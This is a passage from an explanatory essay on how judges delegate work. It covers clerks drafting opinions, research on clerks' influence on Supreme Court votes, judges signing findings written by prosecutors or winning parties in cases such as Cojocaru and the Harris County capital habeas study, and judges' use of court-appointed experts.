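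Lat's main explanation is workload. By one estimate, an appeals judge's caseload is 600% larger than in 1960. Martin reported that each active judge on her court took part in an average of 723 decisions on the merits in a recent year, or about two a day with no days off. Appeals judges normally sit in panels of three, so if they share the writing equally, each is responsible for about 241 opinions or orders a year. That is roughly one every working day, in addition to reading the other two judges' work.

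These numbers show that judges need help, but not that clerks have to write the opinions. Kermit Lipez, an appeals judge in Boston, said he could manage without clerks, but his opinions would be much shorter, more conclusory and less grounded in the record. Delegating the writing is therefore partly a choice by courts to have long explanations written by clerks rather than short ones written by judges.

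How long a clerk stays also matters. Nearly all of the trial judges who answered the 2006 survey by Peppers and colleagues hired recent graduates, about half of them for one year and half for two. In choosing them, the judges cared most about class rank. About two-thirds had also hired a permanent clerk at some point, and for those jobs they cared most about work experience. The federal judiciary's policy-making body had recently limited each trial judge to one permanent clerk in future.

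The Netherlands relies much more on permanent staff. Dutch district courts employ legally trained assistants, who often stay for many years, attend the judges' deliberations and draft judgments. They work for the court rather than for one judge, and a judge generally works with the assistants the court provides. A US judge picks her own clerks and can dismiss them, and about a fifth of the judges in the survey had dismissed a clerk.

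A permanent assistant should make fewer beginner's mistakes than a clerk three months out of law school. But experience also shifts real authority towards the assistant, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. A judge who has just moved into tax cases may have little reason to question an assistant who has handled them for ten years, and may not know enough to do it well.

### What judges lose when clerks write

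Posner argues mainly that writing is a way of finding things out. Someone who has to set out the reasons for a result, step by step, may discover that one of the steps does not work. A judge who discovers this can change her vote, but a clerk would have to tell the judge she is wrong, and Gulati and Posner think few clerks are bold enough. The judge may not find the weak step by editing, because the clerk has already smoothed it over. If this is right, some opinions defend results the judge would have abandoned if she had tried to write the opinion herself.

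Defenders of the judge as manager reply that good editing also exposes weak reasoning. Martin kept asking questions until she understood the draft, and Lipez spent many hours refining and rewriting drafts in cases he had already prepared and decided. Even Posner accepted that some Supreme Court justices had made clerks' drafts their own. Lat acknowledges that judges who barely edit are unlikely to say so, so these accounts probably come from the more careful judges.

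Lat also points out a disadvantage of having the judge write the opinion. If clerks are reluctant to tell a judge that her vote is wrong, they will also be reluctant to criticise an opinion she has just written. And some judges write badly. When Posner clerked at the Supreme Court, he thought the weakest opinions were those of William Douglas, who wrote his own. He was impressed by several of William Brennan's opinions that turned out to be a clerk's work.

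Posner is probably right that writers notice gaps in an argument that editors miss. But catching a missing fact, as with page 47, or a mistake like Blackman's depends more on what the judge reads than on who writes the opinion.

Posner's second complaint is that clerks write opinions that are too long, full of jargon and too concerned with small points of form. Clerks learn formal doctrine and elaborate citation rules in law school, and a year or two later they are drafting the law. He also thinks a judge may poorly understand or soon forget an opinion she did not write, and then have trouble seeing how it affects the next case.

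Lipez agrees that some opinions are too long, but argues that fuller explanations make judges more accountable and the law more predictable. A judge's distinctive style can also survive clerks' drafting. Antonin Scalia did not write most of his first drafts, but revised them so heavily that the opinions were unmistakably his. The point about forgetting is harder to answer, because researchers have looked for clerks' influence in the wording of opinions, and we can't tell from the wording how well a judge remembers an opinion.

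The lawyer and author William Domnarski objects on moral grounds to clerks writing opinions, even perfect ones. He argues that a judge's name on an opinion leads the public to believe the judge wrote it. Usually the judge did not, so the public is misled about who is exercising a judge's power. He calls the practice "not quite plagiarism" and thinks it cannot be legitimate.

James Wynn, an appeals judge in Virginia's circuit, replied to this kind of complaint by asking what it matters how an opinion gets written "as long as it's a good opinion". In Lat's novel, a judge makes the managerial case for delegation by comparing herself to a president, who decides whom to fight but isn't expected to drive a tank. The comparison works for choosing the winner of a case, but less well for the reasons, which, as Dane argued, are supposed to be the judge's own.

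Domnarski's objection would be much weaker if judges said openly that clerks draft their opinions, as Shadur did in a few of his. The public would then know who wrote the opinions, but still not whether the judge had checked them.

### Clerks' politics and Supreme Court votes

Most of the evidence so far comes from judges and clerks describing themselves. Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019), in *Legal Rasputins*, instead looked for clerks' influence in the votes of US Supreme Court justices. Their title comes from William Rehnquist, a former clerk and later chief justice, who dismissed the idea that an eminent lawyer would consciously give up his own views because "a stripling clerk" told him to.

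Conservative justices may hire conservative clerks, so finding that justices with conservative clerks vote conservatively does not show that the clerks influence the votes. The same problem arises when researchers follow one justice over time. A justice who is becoming more liberal may vote more liberally and also hire more liberal clerks, even if the clerks have no influence.

Bonica and colleagues avoided this problem by relying on justices' practice of hiring clerks well in advance. Someone who clerked from July 2015 to June 2016 probably got the job in 2014. If the justice's views changed unexpectedly in late 2015, the change could not have affected the choice of clerk.

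Let *y*ₜ be the share of a justice's votes in term *t* that are conservative, *c*ₜ how conservative the clerks are, and *d*ₜ how conservative the justice is. The model is

*y*ₜ = β*c*ₜ + *d*ₜ

where β is the clerks' influence. Nobody can observe *d*ₜ directly. Subtracting the previous term gives

*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁ = β(*c*ₜ − *c*ₜ₋₁) + (*d*ₜ − *d*ₜ₋₁)

The last bracket is the change in the justice's own views, which the researchers treat as a steady trend plus an unpredictable shift. The justice hired both groups of clerks before that shift, so the shift should be unrelated to the difference between the groups. Once the researchers account for the trend, any remaining link between the change in clerks and the change in votes is an estimate of β.

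This method would fail if justices could foresee how their views would change and hired clerks to match, or if clerks adjusted their own politics to follow the justice after accepting the job. It would underestimate a clerk's influence if that influence lasted beyond the year.

To measure clerks' politics, the researchers checked every clerk against federal records of political donations and placed donors on an existing liberal-to-conservative scale. About 5% of the public has made such a donation, compared with more than 70% of the clerks in the sample.

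The overall effect was modest. A one-standard-deviation change in the clerks' ideology was associated with a change of about one percentage point in the share of conservative votes. A justice would cast about 4% more conservative votes in a term with his or her most conservative clerks than in one with the most liberal, or one or two more for a justice who would otherwise cast forty. The effect was 12% in cases that closely divided the justices, 17% in high-profile cases and 22% in legally significant ones.

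Bonica and colleagues consider two ways this could happen. A justice may delegate the reading and research to a clerk, who then slants the summary, perhaps without meaning to. That should matter most in minor cases, where the justice pays least attention. Or the clerk may argue openly for a result and persuade the justice, which should matter most when the justice is unsure and the clerk cares about the case. The effects were largest in close and important cases, so the researchers infer that clerks persuade justices, though they describe the evidence as suggestive and note that both could be happening.

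The study shows that clerks have influence more convincingly than it shows how they get it. Political donations are a poor guide to how someone would decide a technical dispute over pensions. If a justice left such a case entirely to the clerks, liberal and conservative clerks might well reach the same answer, and the study would find no effect. The small effect in ordinary cases therefore does not show that the justices controlled their clerks in those cases.

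Persuasion is also much less worrying than delegation. A justice who understands a clerk's argument and finds it convincing has still decided the case. Some justices seem to have sought out such arguments. Scalia often hired liberal "counter-clerks" and apparently found their views useful. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he chose subordinates with different aims, which gave him more reason to check their work. Trial judges seem to pay less attention to clerks' politics, since only 15% of those in the 2006 survey said they considered an applicant's political ideology at all.

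### Six clerks describe a judge's chambers

Outsiders rarely find out how a particular judge uses clerks. Wasby notes in *Clerking for an Appellate Judge* that scholars know little about what judges and clerks do together. The losing side cannot question either of them about it, because a judge cannot testify in her own case and, according to *Out of Context*, an article about law clerks, courts extend that rule to the clerk as an extension of the judge.

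A misconduct investigation in Atlanta gave a rare look inside a judge's chambers. In September 2025 a law clerk reported several concerns about a federal trial judge, including that she failed to mentor her clerks and edit their work. According to the Committee on Judicial Conduct and Disability's *In re Judicial Complaint* (2026), a special committee of judges interviewed six of her former clerks. The judicial council of the Eleventh Circuit, which handles complaints against federal judges in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, issued its order in February 2026. The order did not name the judge, but Bloomberg Law identified her as Eleanor Ross. The council privately reprimanded her for matters unrelated to how she supervised clerks' work.

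Ross, a former prosecutor, handled her criminal cases without clerks but used them in civil cases. In the passages of the order that Above the Law quotes, all six clerks said that she gave no direction when she assigned a substantive civil motion, and that she "rarely, if ever, substantively edited" their civil orders. Several were uncomfortable with how much discretion they seemed to have, given their inexperience.

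The clerks generally did not know whether Ross read the parties' filings or the drafts. One said that Ross had several times told a clerk to docket an order (enter it on the official record) within a few minutes of receiving it. Reason quotes another part of the order, in which a career clerk recalled Ross making a remark in the middle of a civil trial that suggested she had only recently read, for the first time, the order denying summary judgment in that case.

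Ross told the committee that closely reviewing clerks' drafts was the most efficient way to handle so many cases. She said she was always available for legal questions and edited 30% to 40% of draft orders. She also told investigators that she may have relied too heavily on clerks in the past, according to Bloomberg Law's *Atlanta Judge Recusal Sought Over Faulty Handling of Civil Cases* (2026).

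Her figure and the clerks' account could both be true if most of her edits were minor. She may also have read the drafts she left alone and found nothing to change. A few minutes is long enough to read a two-page order but not to check a long ruling against the evidence. The remark during the trial is the most telling evidence, though it is one person's memory of one case. If the career clerk understood it correctly, Ross had sent a case to trial based on reasons she had not read.

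The special committee wrote that it was "troubled" by the clerks' account and by Ross's own admission that she was not engaged in resolving civil cases. But it concluded that the facts did not support a finding of misconduct, and it accepted her promise to be more engaged and more open to discussing cases. In May 2026 the national committee that reviews such orders affirmed this one, noting in a footnote that the investigation had not substantiated misconduct in the supervision or treatment of staff.

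The findings soon came up in a lawsuit much like the warehouse case. Waring Lester, who had worked for UPS for 34 years, had sued the company for race discrimination, and Ross had granted summary judgment to UPS. His lawyers asked her to withdraw from the case, arguing that a reasonable observer could question whether a judge had independently reviewed his claims. They said her ruling had called one of his allegations a "new theory" although it was in his original complaint. If they are right, someone failed to compare the draft with the complaint, as in Blackman's case.

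UPS called the recusal request meritless. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Federal judge won't recuse in UPS race bias case amid misconduct inquiry* (2026) reports that Ross denied it in July 2026 and wrote that the argument based on her "chambers operation" was no better than Lester's other arguments. Lester's lawyers failed to get her recused even though they had learned far more about how a judge worked than losing parties usually do.

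### How much delegation is too much

Ross's critics say she delegated too much, but it is hard to know how much delegation would have been right. Gulati, who with two colleagues has interviewed around 150 federal judges, told Lat that anyone who makes this complaint needs "a baseline of optimal delegation", and that the interviews had not made one easy to find. Judges decide for themselves how to run their chambers, rarely compare notes and have jobs for life.

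No one knows how unusual Ross was, either. Blackman thinks near-complete delegation happens in every federal court. Lat believes the vast majority of judges supervise their clerks properly, although one former clerk told him that in more than three years of working for three judges, he could remember only one time a judge overruled his recommendation on a motion. In *Law Clerks, Judicial Power, and the Code of Silence*, Segall (2018) recalls clerking in the 1980s in the same district as Ross's court. When a colleague asked whether the clerks had looked over a poorly reasoned opinion before the judge released it, Segall answered that the colleague should probably have asked whether the judge had looked it over before the clerk released it.

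All of this relies on memory and conversation. In the 2006 survey, 81% of trial judges said that trial judges did not depend too much on their clerks, but they were assessing themselves.

Lat gives several reasons not to worry too much. Clerks are usually able and hard-working, some have years of experience, and the losing party can appeal. Several former clerks also told him that most cases are easy. One estimated that 90% are, and that only the other 10% call for judgment.

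But somebody has to decide which cases belong to the 10%. If clerks decide, the judge will concentrate on the cases they found difficult and may never notice one they wrongly thought was easy. Blackman was absorbed by the new legal issue in his case and missed the simple reason the court should not have reached it. Appeals catch only some of these mistakes. Peppers and colleagues found that fewer than one in five federal trial court cases led to an appeal in the year to September 2006.

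The Bloomberg Law opinion piece *Judge Ross Sex Scandal Overlooks a More Important Conversation* proposes a constitutional limit that would keep clerks from becoming "the effective first-line decision makers" in cases that the parties believe a judge is deciding. But if Lat is right that most trial judges let clerks make the first recommendation, most of them could be violating that limit, including those who then check the recommendation carefully.

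Gulati's objection is a good reason not to discipline judges for delegating more than the ideal amount, but a much weaker reason not to set a minimum that judges must do themselves. In the 1936 *Morgan* case, the Supreme Court required the official who made an order to have considered the evidence, without needing a theory of how best to run the Department of Agriculture. A similar rule might require judges to read an order, and the main documents it relies on, before signing it. Reading the order alone would not have revealed Blackman's mistake.

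Blackman suggests that the council could have tested Ross's account by comparing the clerks' drafts with the final orders, and by measuring how long she had each draft before she had it docketed. The times would show which long orders were docketed too quickly for anyone to have read them, but they wouldn't catch a judge who left a draft unread in her inbox until the next morning.

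## Signing reasons written by one of the parties

A law clerk who leaves page 47 out of a memo has probably missed it, but the employer's lawyer in the warehouse case has a motive to leave it out, because that page could lose the client the case. Even so, judges often ask the winning side's lawyer to write the findings of fact, and sometimes the whole opinion, and then sign what the lawyer sends.

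Judges sign reasons written by one of the parties mainly to save time. *The Ghost in the Courtroom* (Ulate, 2019) counts about 30,000 state judges and 1,700 federal judges in the United States but only a little over 15,000 law clerks, so many state judges have nobody to draft for them. In 2008 the median state court had more than 1,500 non-traffic cases per judge, or about six per working day. *Unoriginal Sin* (Richmond, 2013) reports that senior lawyers advise junior ones to write briefs that judges will be tempted to copy.

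In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior gains more from checking a subordinate whose aims differ from her own, so a judge should check a party's draft most closely. But a judge who has already decided for the employer may feel that she and the employer's lawyer now want the same thing. Their aims still differ, because she wants reasons that explain her decision, while the lawyer wants reasons that will survive an appeal, whether or not they influenced it. J. Skelly Wright, a federal judge whom Ulate quotes, warned new judges in the early 1960s not to sign "what some lawyer puts under your nose". He expected lawyers to state their side as strongly as they could, which would not help an appeals court learn why the judge had ruled as he did.

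### Findings that count as the court's own

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for North Carolina and nearby states, used to be suspicious of drafts written by one of the parties. In *Holsey v. Armour & Co.* (1982), it wrote that these drafts carried less weight than a judge's independent findings because of their adversarial tone.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985). Anderson, the only woman among eight applicants to run the city's recreation programmes, sued for sex discrimination after the job went to a man. After the trial, the judge set out his essential findings in a memorandum and told her lawyer to draft a more detailed version consistent with them. The city responded to the draft at length, and the judge's final findings differed considerably from it. The Fourth Circuit still scrutinised them more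 closely than usual because her lawyer had written the draft.

The justices criticised judges who adopt the winning side's draft findings verbatim, particularly when the findings cite no evidence, and recognised that a lawyer who knows he has won may exaggerate. But they treated even verbatim findings as the court's own, which an appeals court may reverse only for clear error. They did not need to settle that point to decide the case, because Anderson's judge had not copied the draft word for word.

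Appeals courts defer to a trial judge's findings largely because the judge heard the witnesses and weighed what they said. That reason no longer applies if a lawyer did the weighing, but appeals courts still defer under *Anderson*. A Connecticut court defended this deference in *Finan v. Finan* (2007), one of many rulings collected in LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions*. It reasoned that conscientious appeal judges will examine the record anyway if the loser complains that the evidence does not support a finding. That review should catch findings that no evidence supports. It helps much less when the evidence supported both sides' accounts and only the winner's lawyer chose between them.

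The judge in *Anderson* had at least told the lawyer what he had found. In *Clifford v. Klein* (1983), Maine's highest court threw out a judgment because the trial judge had asked the winning side to draft findings without indicating his reasons. The evidence was so long and conflicting that the lawyer could not have guessed them. A judge who reads such a draft may well agree with it, but the lawyer who wrote it was explaining a decision without knowing the judge's reasons.

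### A private request in a death penalty case

Lawrence Jefferson was on death row in Georgia for killing a co-worker while they were fishing. A car had run over his head when he was two. Before the trial a psychologist, Gary Dudley, recommended tests for brain damage, but Jefferson's lawyers never arranged them. Jefferson later argued in state court that his lawyers had been incompetent not to. The lawyers testified that Dudley had told them further investigation might be a waste of time. Dudley swore in an affidavit that he had never suggested this, so the judge had to decide whom to believe.

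After the hearing, the judge privately asked the State's lawyers to write the court's opinion. Jefferson said, and the State did not dispute in the Supreme Court, that the judge neither asked Jefferson's lawyers for a draft nor told them about the request. The State's lawyers wrote that Dudley had discouraged the tests. They also discussed statements by a witness who had never testified. The judge adopted the opinion verbatim.

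When Jefferson went to federal court, the appeals court considered itself "duty-bound" to accept the finding about Dudley because the record gave it fair support. In *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court vacated that ruling. Jefferson had filed his case under an older statute with eight exceptions to the rule that federal courts presume state courts' findings correct. The appeals court had considered only the exception for findings the record does not support, and had overlooked those for unfair procedures. The justices added that they had never considered whether verbatim adoption is lawful when a judge

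- asks one side for the findings without the other side's knowledge,
- gives the other side no opportunity to criticise them or submit its own, or
- adopts findings whose text suggests that the judge may not have read them.

The Court decided only that a federal court applying the old statute had to consider Jefferson's complaint about the procedure, even if the record supported the finding. It did not hold that any of the circumstances on this list makes a judgment unlawful, or decide whether Jefferson's lawyers had failed him. It also did not decide whether the Georgia findings deserved the presumption, and sent that question back because the lower courts had not established exactly what the judge had done.

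The first two circumstances matter because they excluded the people most likely to catch a mistake. Jefferson's lawyers had attended the hearing and would have noticed that the draft mentioned a witness who wasn't there. The third is different because it suggests that the judge may not have read the draft, which could happen even if both sides had seen it.

### 321 copied paragraphs

Some US appeals courts are stricter when a judge copies the legal reasoning as well as the facts. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), the Third Circuit reviewed an opinion that was essentially the winning side's draft, with tidier grammar and style and two minor changes of substance. The court declined to apply *Anderson* because that case was about findings of fact. It described a judicial opinion as "tangible proof to the litigants" that the judge had wrestled with their arguments, and it reversed because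 a copied opinion doesn't provide that proof.

Reading the draft is not always enough, either. In *Andre v. Bendix Corp.* (1985), a trial judge adopted about 54 of the 55 pages of the winner's brief, including its typing errors and its references to numbered "Facts" that appeared only in another document. The winner could point to about 94 places where the judge had changed the text, so the appeals court in Chicago was certain that the judge had read it. The court still thought the loser should have a new trial because the findings were inadequate.

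The copying in Canada's leading case was far more extensive than the editing in *Bright*. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013), a boy had suffered permanent brain damage at birth. After a 30-day trial, the judge found three doctors, a nurse and the hospital liable for $4 million. According to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013), he copied 321 of his 368 paragraphs of reasons almost word for word from the plaintiffs' closing submissions, without saying so. He wrote 40 himself and mixed the two in the other seven. His changes to the copied paragraphs were of the kind that turn "it is submitted" into "I have concluded". Richmond reports that only 30 of the 222 paragraphs about liability were in the judge's own words, and that none of those required independent reasoning. British Columbia's appeal court ordered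 a new trial.

The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin started from a presumption that judges keep their oath to consider the evidence with an open mind and decide independently. The losing party has to rebut it with cogent evidence. The test is whether a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would conclude that the judge "did not put her mind to" the issues.

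Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn't Wrong of Itself* (2013) lists her examples of what might show that a judge did not decide a case independently and impartially. The reasons may be missing or unintelligible. The judge may have ruled before receiving submissions on an important issue, or someone may have overheard him promising to find for one side whatever the evidence. Extensive copying is also evidence, but it is not enough on its own. Crediting the source makes no difference, because a judge can acknowledge a passage without having thought about it.

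The trial judge had rejected some of the plaintiffs' submissions, changed the damages they asked for and stated his final conclusions in his own words. The Supreme Court held that this was enough to show he had addressed the issues. But on the merits, the Court found serious errors in the case against four of the five defendants and left only one doctor liable. For example, the judge had held the nurse responsible for reacting too slowly, although nobody could have delivered the baby in time to prevent the injury.

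If the test of real authority is whether a judge catches a delegate's errors, this judge did badly. He had copied nearly all the reasoning on liability, so the errors there probably came from the plaintiffs' lawyers. Judges also make such errors when they write their own reasons, so the errors don't prove that he failed to think about the case. But Richmond has good reason to find the result a mystery, unless the "reasonable person" in the legal test is really a fellow judge.

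A party can rebut the presumption. In *Sorger v. Bank of Nova Scotia*, a 1998 Ontario case that a lawyer describes in a comment on Slaw, the judge had copied all of his reasons from one side's arguments. The appeal succeeded because there was no sign that he had tried to consider the case fairly.

England's Court of Appeal faced the same problem in May 2013, the month of the Canadian decision. In *Crinion v IG Markets*, a father and son had run up large debts on trading accounts (Kingsley Napley, *Case update*, 2013), and the judge took almost all of his judgment against them from the closing submissions of the trading firm's barrister. The Crinions' lawyers argued that whether the judge had thought independently was "of its nature unknowable", so the impression his judgment gave was what mattered. The Irish Times' *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses* reports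 that Lord Justice Underhill called the copying "thoroughly bad practice" but accepted that the judge had assessed the case for himself. Sir Stephen Sedley observed that computers had made such copying "seductively easy" and also "embarrassingly easy" to demonstrate. He agreed, with some reluctance, that the judgment contained just enough to answer the Crinions' arguments, and the court dismissed the appeal.

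The Crinions' lawyers had identified the main weakness of the presumption, which is that the losing party must prove what went on in the judge's mind. In the United States, the 1941 *Morgan* decision stops that party from asking the judge, so the evidence has to come from the text and the dates. This evidence is often ambiguous in a single case, but it is harder to explain away across nearly two hundred cases.

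### Death penalty findings in Houston

*The Problem of "Rubber-Stamping" in State Capital Habeas Proceedings* (2018), by Steiker, Marcus and Posel, three law teachers at the University of Texas, studies Harris County, which includes Houston and has carried out more executions than any US state except Texas. The three collected the court files of prisoners who had challenged their death sentences since 1995 with evidence from outside the trial record, often evidence their lawyers had failed to look for. Texas law requires both sides to submit proposed findings in these cases. The trial judge then makes findings and a recommendation, and the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals decides the case.

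The researchers found complete records for 199 sets of findings, and prosecutors had opposed the prisoner in 191 of them. In those 191 contested sets:

- Prosecutors proposed 21,275 findings and conclusions, and judges adopted 20,261 of them (95%) verbatim.
- Judges adopted every one of the prosecutors' proposals in 183 sets (96%). In 167 of these they did not even change the heading, which still described the findings as the State's or the respondent's proposals.
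- Judges recommended against the prisoner 185 times, and wrote something of their own in two of those.
- The researchers could confirm that the judge had held a live hearing in only 25.

Most of these prisoners may have had weak claims, in which case careful judges would also have ruled against them. That would explain the recommendations better than it explains why judges left the wording unchanged. The average set contained 111 findings. If a careful judge wanted to correct just one finding in 100, scattered at random, she would sign only about a third of the sets unchanged (0.99¹¹¹ ≈ 0.33). Careful judges would adopt 96% of the sets unchanged only if they disagreed with about one finding in 2,600. Real mistakes cluster in badly prepared documents, so the calculation is rough, but the gap between one in 100 and one in 2,600 is very large.

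The signing dates also suggest little independent review. One judge adopted 169 findings on the day prosecutors filed them, in a case with a four-day hearing. Another signed 105 findings the day after filing. In Ray Freeney's case, the judge signed the prosecutors' supplementary findings thirteen days before the deadline for submissions, before Freeney had filed his own. In another case, a judge signed the State's findings although the case was assigned to a different judge. She withdrew them as "signed in error", but by then the assigned judge had signed an identical copy.

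The delay between filing and signing can make a judge's review look shorter or longer than it was. One judge signed the State's findings six days before the State filed them, so he must have received them some other way. Handwritten notes in the files suggest how this could happen. A prosecutor asked a court employee not to send proposed findings up to the judge, because the prosecutor would deliver a copy. A judge who receives a draft privately may have had weeks to study it, but the prisoner's lawyers have had no chance to answer it.

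Judges also left mistakes in the findings they signed. One set of 99 findings had a numbering error just above the judge's signature. In Anthony Medina's case, the judge adopted 254 findings that repeatedly misspelled the surname of Medina's trial lawyer, Jack Millin, as "Mullin". The same misspelling appeared throughout a sworn statement by Millin's co-counsel, who had worked with Millin before. The researchers conclude that the prosecutor had written both documents, and that the judge was therefore relying on one of the prosecutor's texts to confirm another. Marcus, one of the three researchers, represents Medina in federal court, so their account of the case should be read with caution, but the misspellings are in the court files.

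Steven Butler's case is even harder to explain innocently. The judge had rejected his claim of intellectual disability largely on the evidence of a psychologist, George Denkowski, who later reached an agreement with the state licensing board to stop evaluating death row prisoners. The Court of Criminal Appeals sent the case back for the judge to reconsider. The judge asked only the prosecutors for new findings. They deleted the word "credible" from references to Denkowski's "credible affidavit", removed two of the references and left the conclusions the same. The judge signed the findings they wrote.

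Steiker and colleagues suggest several causes. Harris County's trial judges have no law clerks and had unusually many capital cases. They must win partisan elections, and at least 37 of the 47 who signed findings had worked for the office whose drafts they signed. But the researchers think the practice lasted mainly because higher courts accepted it. The Court of Criminal Appeals gives trial judges' findings of historical fact "almost total deference", and an earlier statewide study found that it adopted trial courts' findings and conclusions in 92% of the cases examined. It scrutinised recommendations in favour of prisoners much more closely. In rejecting one, it pointed out that the judge had signed on her last day in office, although it had accepted findings for the State from other departing judges.

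Federal courts then deferred to the same findings under the 1996 Act, which had also applied to Schexnayder's case in Louisiana. Martin Draughon was one of the few to win despite that deference. He said he had fired over a crowd while escaping from a robbery and had not meant to hit anyone. The state judge signed findings, written by the State, that dismissed his new evidence that the bullet had ricocheted. A federal court held a hearing, heard evidence that contradicted those findings and ruled for him.

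### Eighty-nine pages over a weekend

Doyle Hamm's case in Alabama shows how much a reader can infer from a single order. A jury convicted him of murdering a motel clerk. At sentencing, his lawyer called two witnesses, Hamm's sister and a bailiff, and finished in nineteen minutes. New lawyers later gathered evidence that Hamm had low intelligence, seizures and head injuries, and asked for another sentencing hearing. On Friday, 3 December 1999, the State submitted an 89-page "Proposed Memorandum Opinion" rejecting the request, and the judge signed it the following Monday.

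The timing alone is not conclusive. At two minutes a page, someone could read 89 pages in about three hours. Checking them against the transcript and exhibits would take far longer, and Adalberto Jordan, a federal appeals judge, was referring to that work when he said, "It just can't be done." A judge who already knew the record well and had made up his mind might have done that checking over the weekend.

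A judge who had read the text would probably have changed something, but Hamm's judge adopted all 89 pages verbatim and left the word "Proposed" in the title. That one overlooked word means little. In *Andre*, though, the 94 changes convinced the appeals court that the judge had read the text, and Hamm's judge left no such evidence.

Cohen, in *The Death Penalty Case Where Prosecutors Wrote the Judge's 'Opinion'*, notes that the State's lawyers, in their draft opinion, dismissed the new evidence as "cumulative", meaning that it largely repeated what the jury had already heard. But the jury had heard no expert evidence about Hamm's seizures or head injuries. There may be a legal answer to this, but a judge who compared the draft with the nineteen-minute defence should have wanted to see it. Alabama judges often signed such drafts. A 2003 study found that prosecutors had written the entire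 order in 17 of 20 recent capital cases in which judges denied relief.

Together these signs make it likely that the judge did not check the draft against the record. They are weaker evidence for the allegation by Hamm's lawyers that he did not read it at all. Neither Ulate nor Cohen describes a secret request or an imaginary witness like those in Jefferson's case.

None of this helped Hamm. Jordan's court "strongly criticized" the practice in a footnote but upheld the order, and in 2016 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Alabama argued that it did not matter who wrote the order or whether the judge had read it, because Hamm had not proved its contents wrong. That argument would be reasonable if the federal courts had examined his claim afresh, but they deferred to the order as a state judge's decision, so Alabama's lawyers received deference for their own draft. In 2018 the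 State tried for hours to find a vein for Hamm's lethal injection and failed, and it later agreed not to try again.

Ulate proposes that appeals courts review an order de novo when there is evidence that the judge adopted a prosecutor's draft uncritically or gave the defence no chance to reply. She would also require judges to write the legal analysis themselves. Steiker and colleagues doubt that a rule requiring independent findings would achieve much on its own, because judges could tinker with the State's draft and present it as their own. One Harris County judge had already issued findings headed "The Trial Court's Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law" that were identical in substance to the prosecutor's draft and repeated a mistake in its numbering. De novo review would be harder to evade, since a prosecutor would gain much less from having a judge sign a draft unread.

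## Taking advice from neutral experts and assessors

A neutral expert has no client in the case, so a judge has less reason to fear bias from the expert than from a prosecutor who drafts her findings. But judges mostly consult experts about subjects they don't understand themselves. A judge can check a cited page of a deposition by reading it, but she could read an economist's calculation without noticing that he chose the wrong interest rate. In practice, the expert largely decides such questions.

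Courts in the United States, England, Germany and France get this kind of help in four main ways.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the person | What the parties see | How they can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US court-appointed expert (Federal Rule of Evidence 706) | The judge, sometimes from the parties' nominations | The expert's findings | Questioning under oath before trial and at trial |
| US technical adviser | The judge | Whatever the judge discloses | No general right to question the adviser |
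| English assessor | The court, after notifying the parties | Any written report; in ship collision cases, also the assessor's answers to the judge | Argument to the judge, but no questioning of the assessor |
| German or French court expert | The court, which also instructs the expert | A report, usually written | Comments on the report; in Germany, also questions at a hearing |

### Deciding that help is needed

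Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 706. Court-Appointed Expert Witnesses*, a federal judge can appoint an expert without a party's request, and can order the parties to explain why the court should not do so. Few judges use this power. *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993) surveyed all 537 active federal trial judges. Of the 431 who replied, 86 (20%) had appointed an expert under the rule, and 45 of those had done so only once.

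About three-quarters of the one-time users who were asked said their latest trial had included technical evidence. Of the judges who answered the question, 87% thought an appointed expert could help in at least some cases, though one judge who distrusted the whole idea told the researchers, "To appoint an expert is to decide the case." When the researchers asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare, 50 described them as an extraordinary step for unusual cases, and 39 cited respect for the adversarial system, in which the parties' lawyers find and test the evidence. Fourteen mentioned the difficulty of finding a neutral person. Payment was another common obstacle, because the parties usually bear the cost and one of them may have no money.

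Most of the one-time users had turned to an expert because the ordinary process had failed. In 27 of their 45 cases, both sides had experts, who often contradicted each other on almost everything. In 13, at least one side had no expert, typically because it could not afford one.

A judge in this position can rule against whichever side had the burden of proof. One judge considered doing this in a dispute over a planned school for children with multiple disabilities, which opponents said would stand on a seismic fault. He thought it would be unfair, because the defendants had refused access for tests that might have settled the question. After the trial he reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The tests ruled out the danger, and the judge allowed the construction. This was an unusually good use of an expert, because the advice produced results that both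 sides could examine and the judge did not have to rely on anyone's opinion about the fault.

Judges often realise too late that they need help. Fourteen judges had to appoint an expert just before or during a trial because of unexpected difficulties, and most wished they had done it earlier. Almost all these late appointments were in trials without a jury, where the judge could interrupt the proceedings.

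Sidak (2013), in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*, still described the procedure as rarely used. He wrote this after Richard Posner, the judge who objected to clerks drafting opinions, had appointed him to advise on damages. Some states restrict the procedure further. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 706* generally bars judges from choosing their own experts on issues that a jury will decide. In Germany and France, courts normally resolve technical disputes by appointing an expert, so a judge can ask for help without first concluding that the parties have failed.

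### Choosing the person

Only six of 66 judges told Cecil and Willging that they had trouble finding a neutral expert, perhaps because many asked people they knew. In 41 of the 66 appointments, the judge chose the expert without suggestions from the parties, and 29 of those choices relied on personal or professional contacts. Some judges appointed friends or former law clerks. One asked his wife, who worked in the relevant field, to suggest candidates and a reasonable fee.

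The researchers found no sign that this had caused harm, but they interviewed only the judges, who were unlikely to know if it had. A friend may have no stake in the case and still be on one side of a professional dispute. Judges who wrote to medical schools or professional associations faced less of this risk. One judge did so for asbestos cases and compiled a list of about a dozen doctors with no ties to either side.

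In *Reilly v. United States*, Raymond Pettine, a federal judge in Rhode Island, had to calculate the lifetime earnings that a baby girl had lost through a negligent injury at birth. He explains that he did not feel able to judge the economists' arguments without a guide, so he looked for an adviser by telephone (Pettine, 1988). He first called an economist at Brown University and described the case in general terms. The economist asked whether the child was Heather Reilly, because her lawyer had already spoken to him about the case, and Pettine ended the call. A second economist declined, and a third, Arthur Meade of the University of Rhode Island, accepted.

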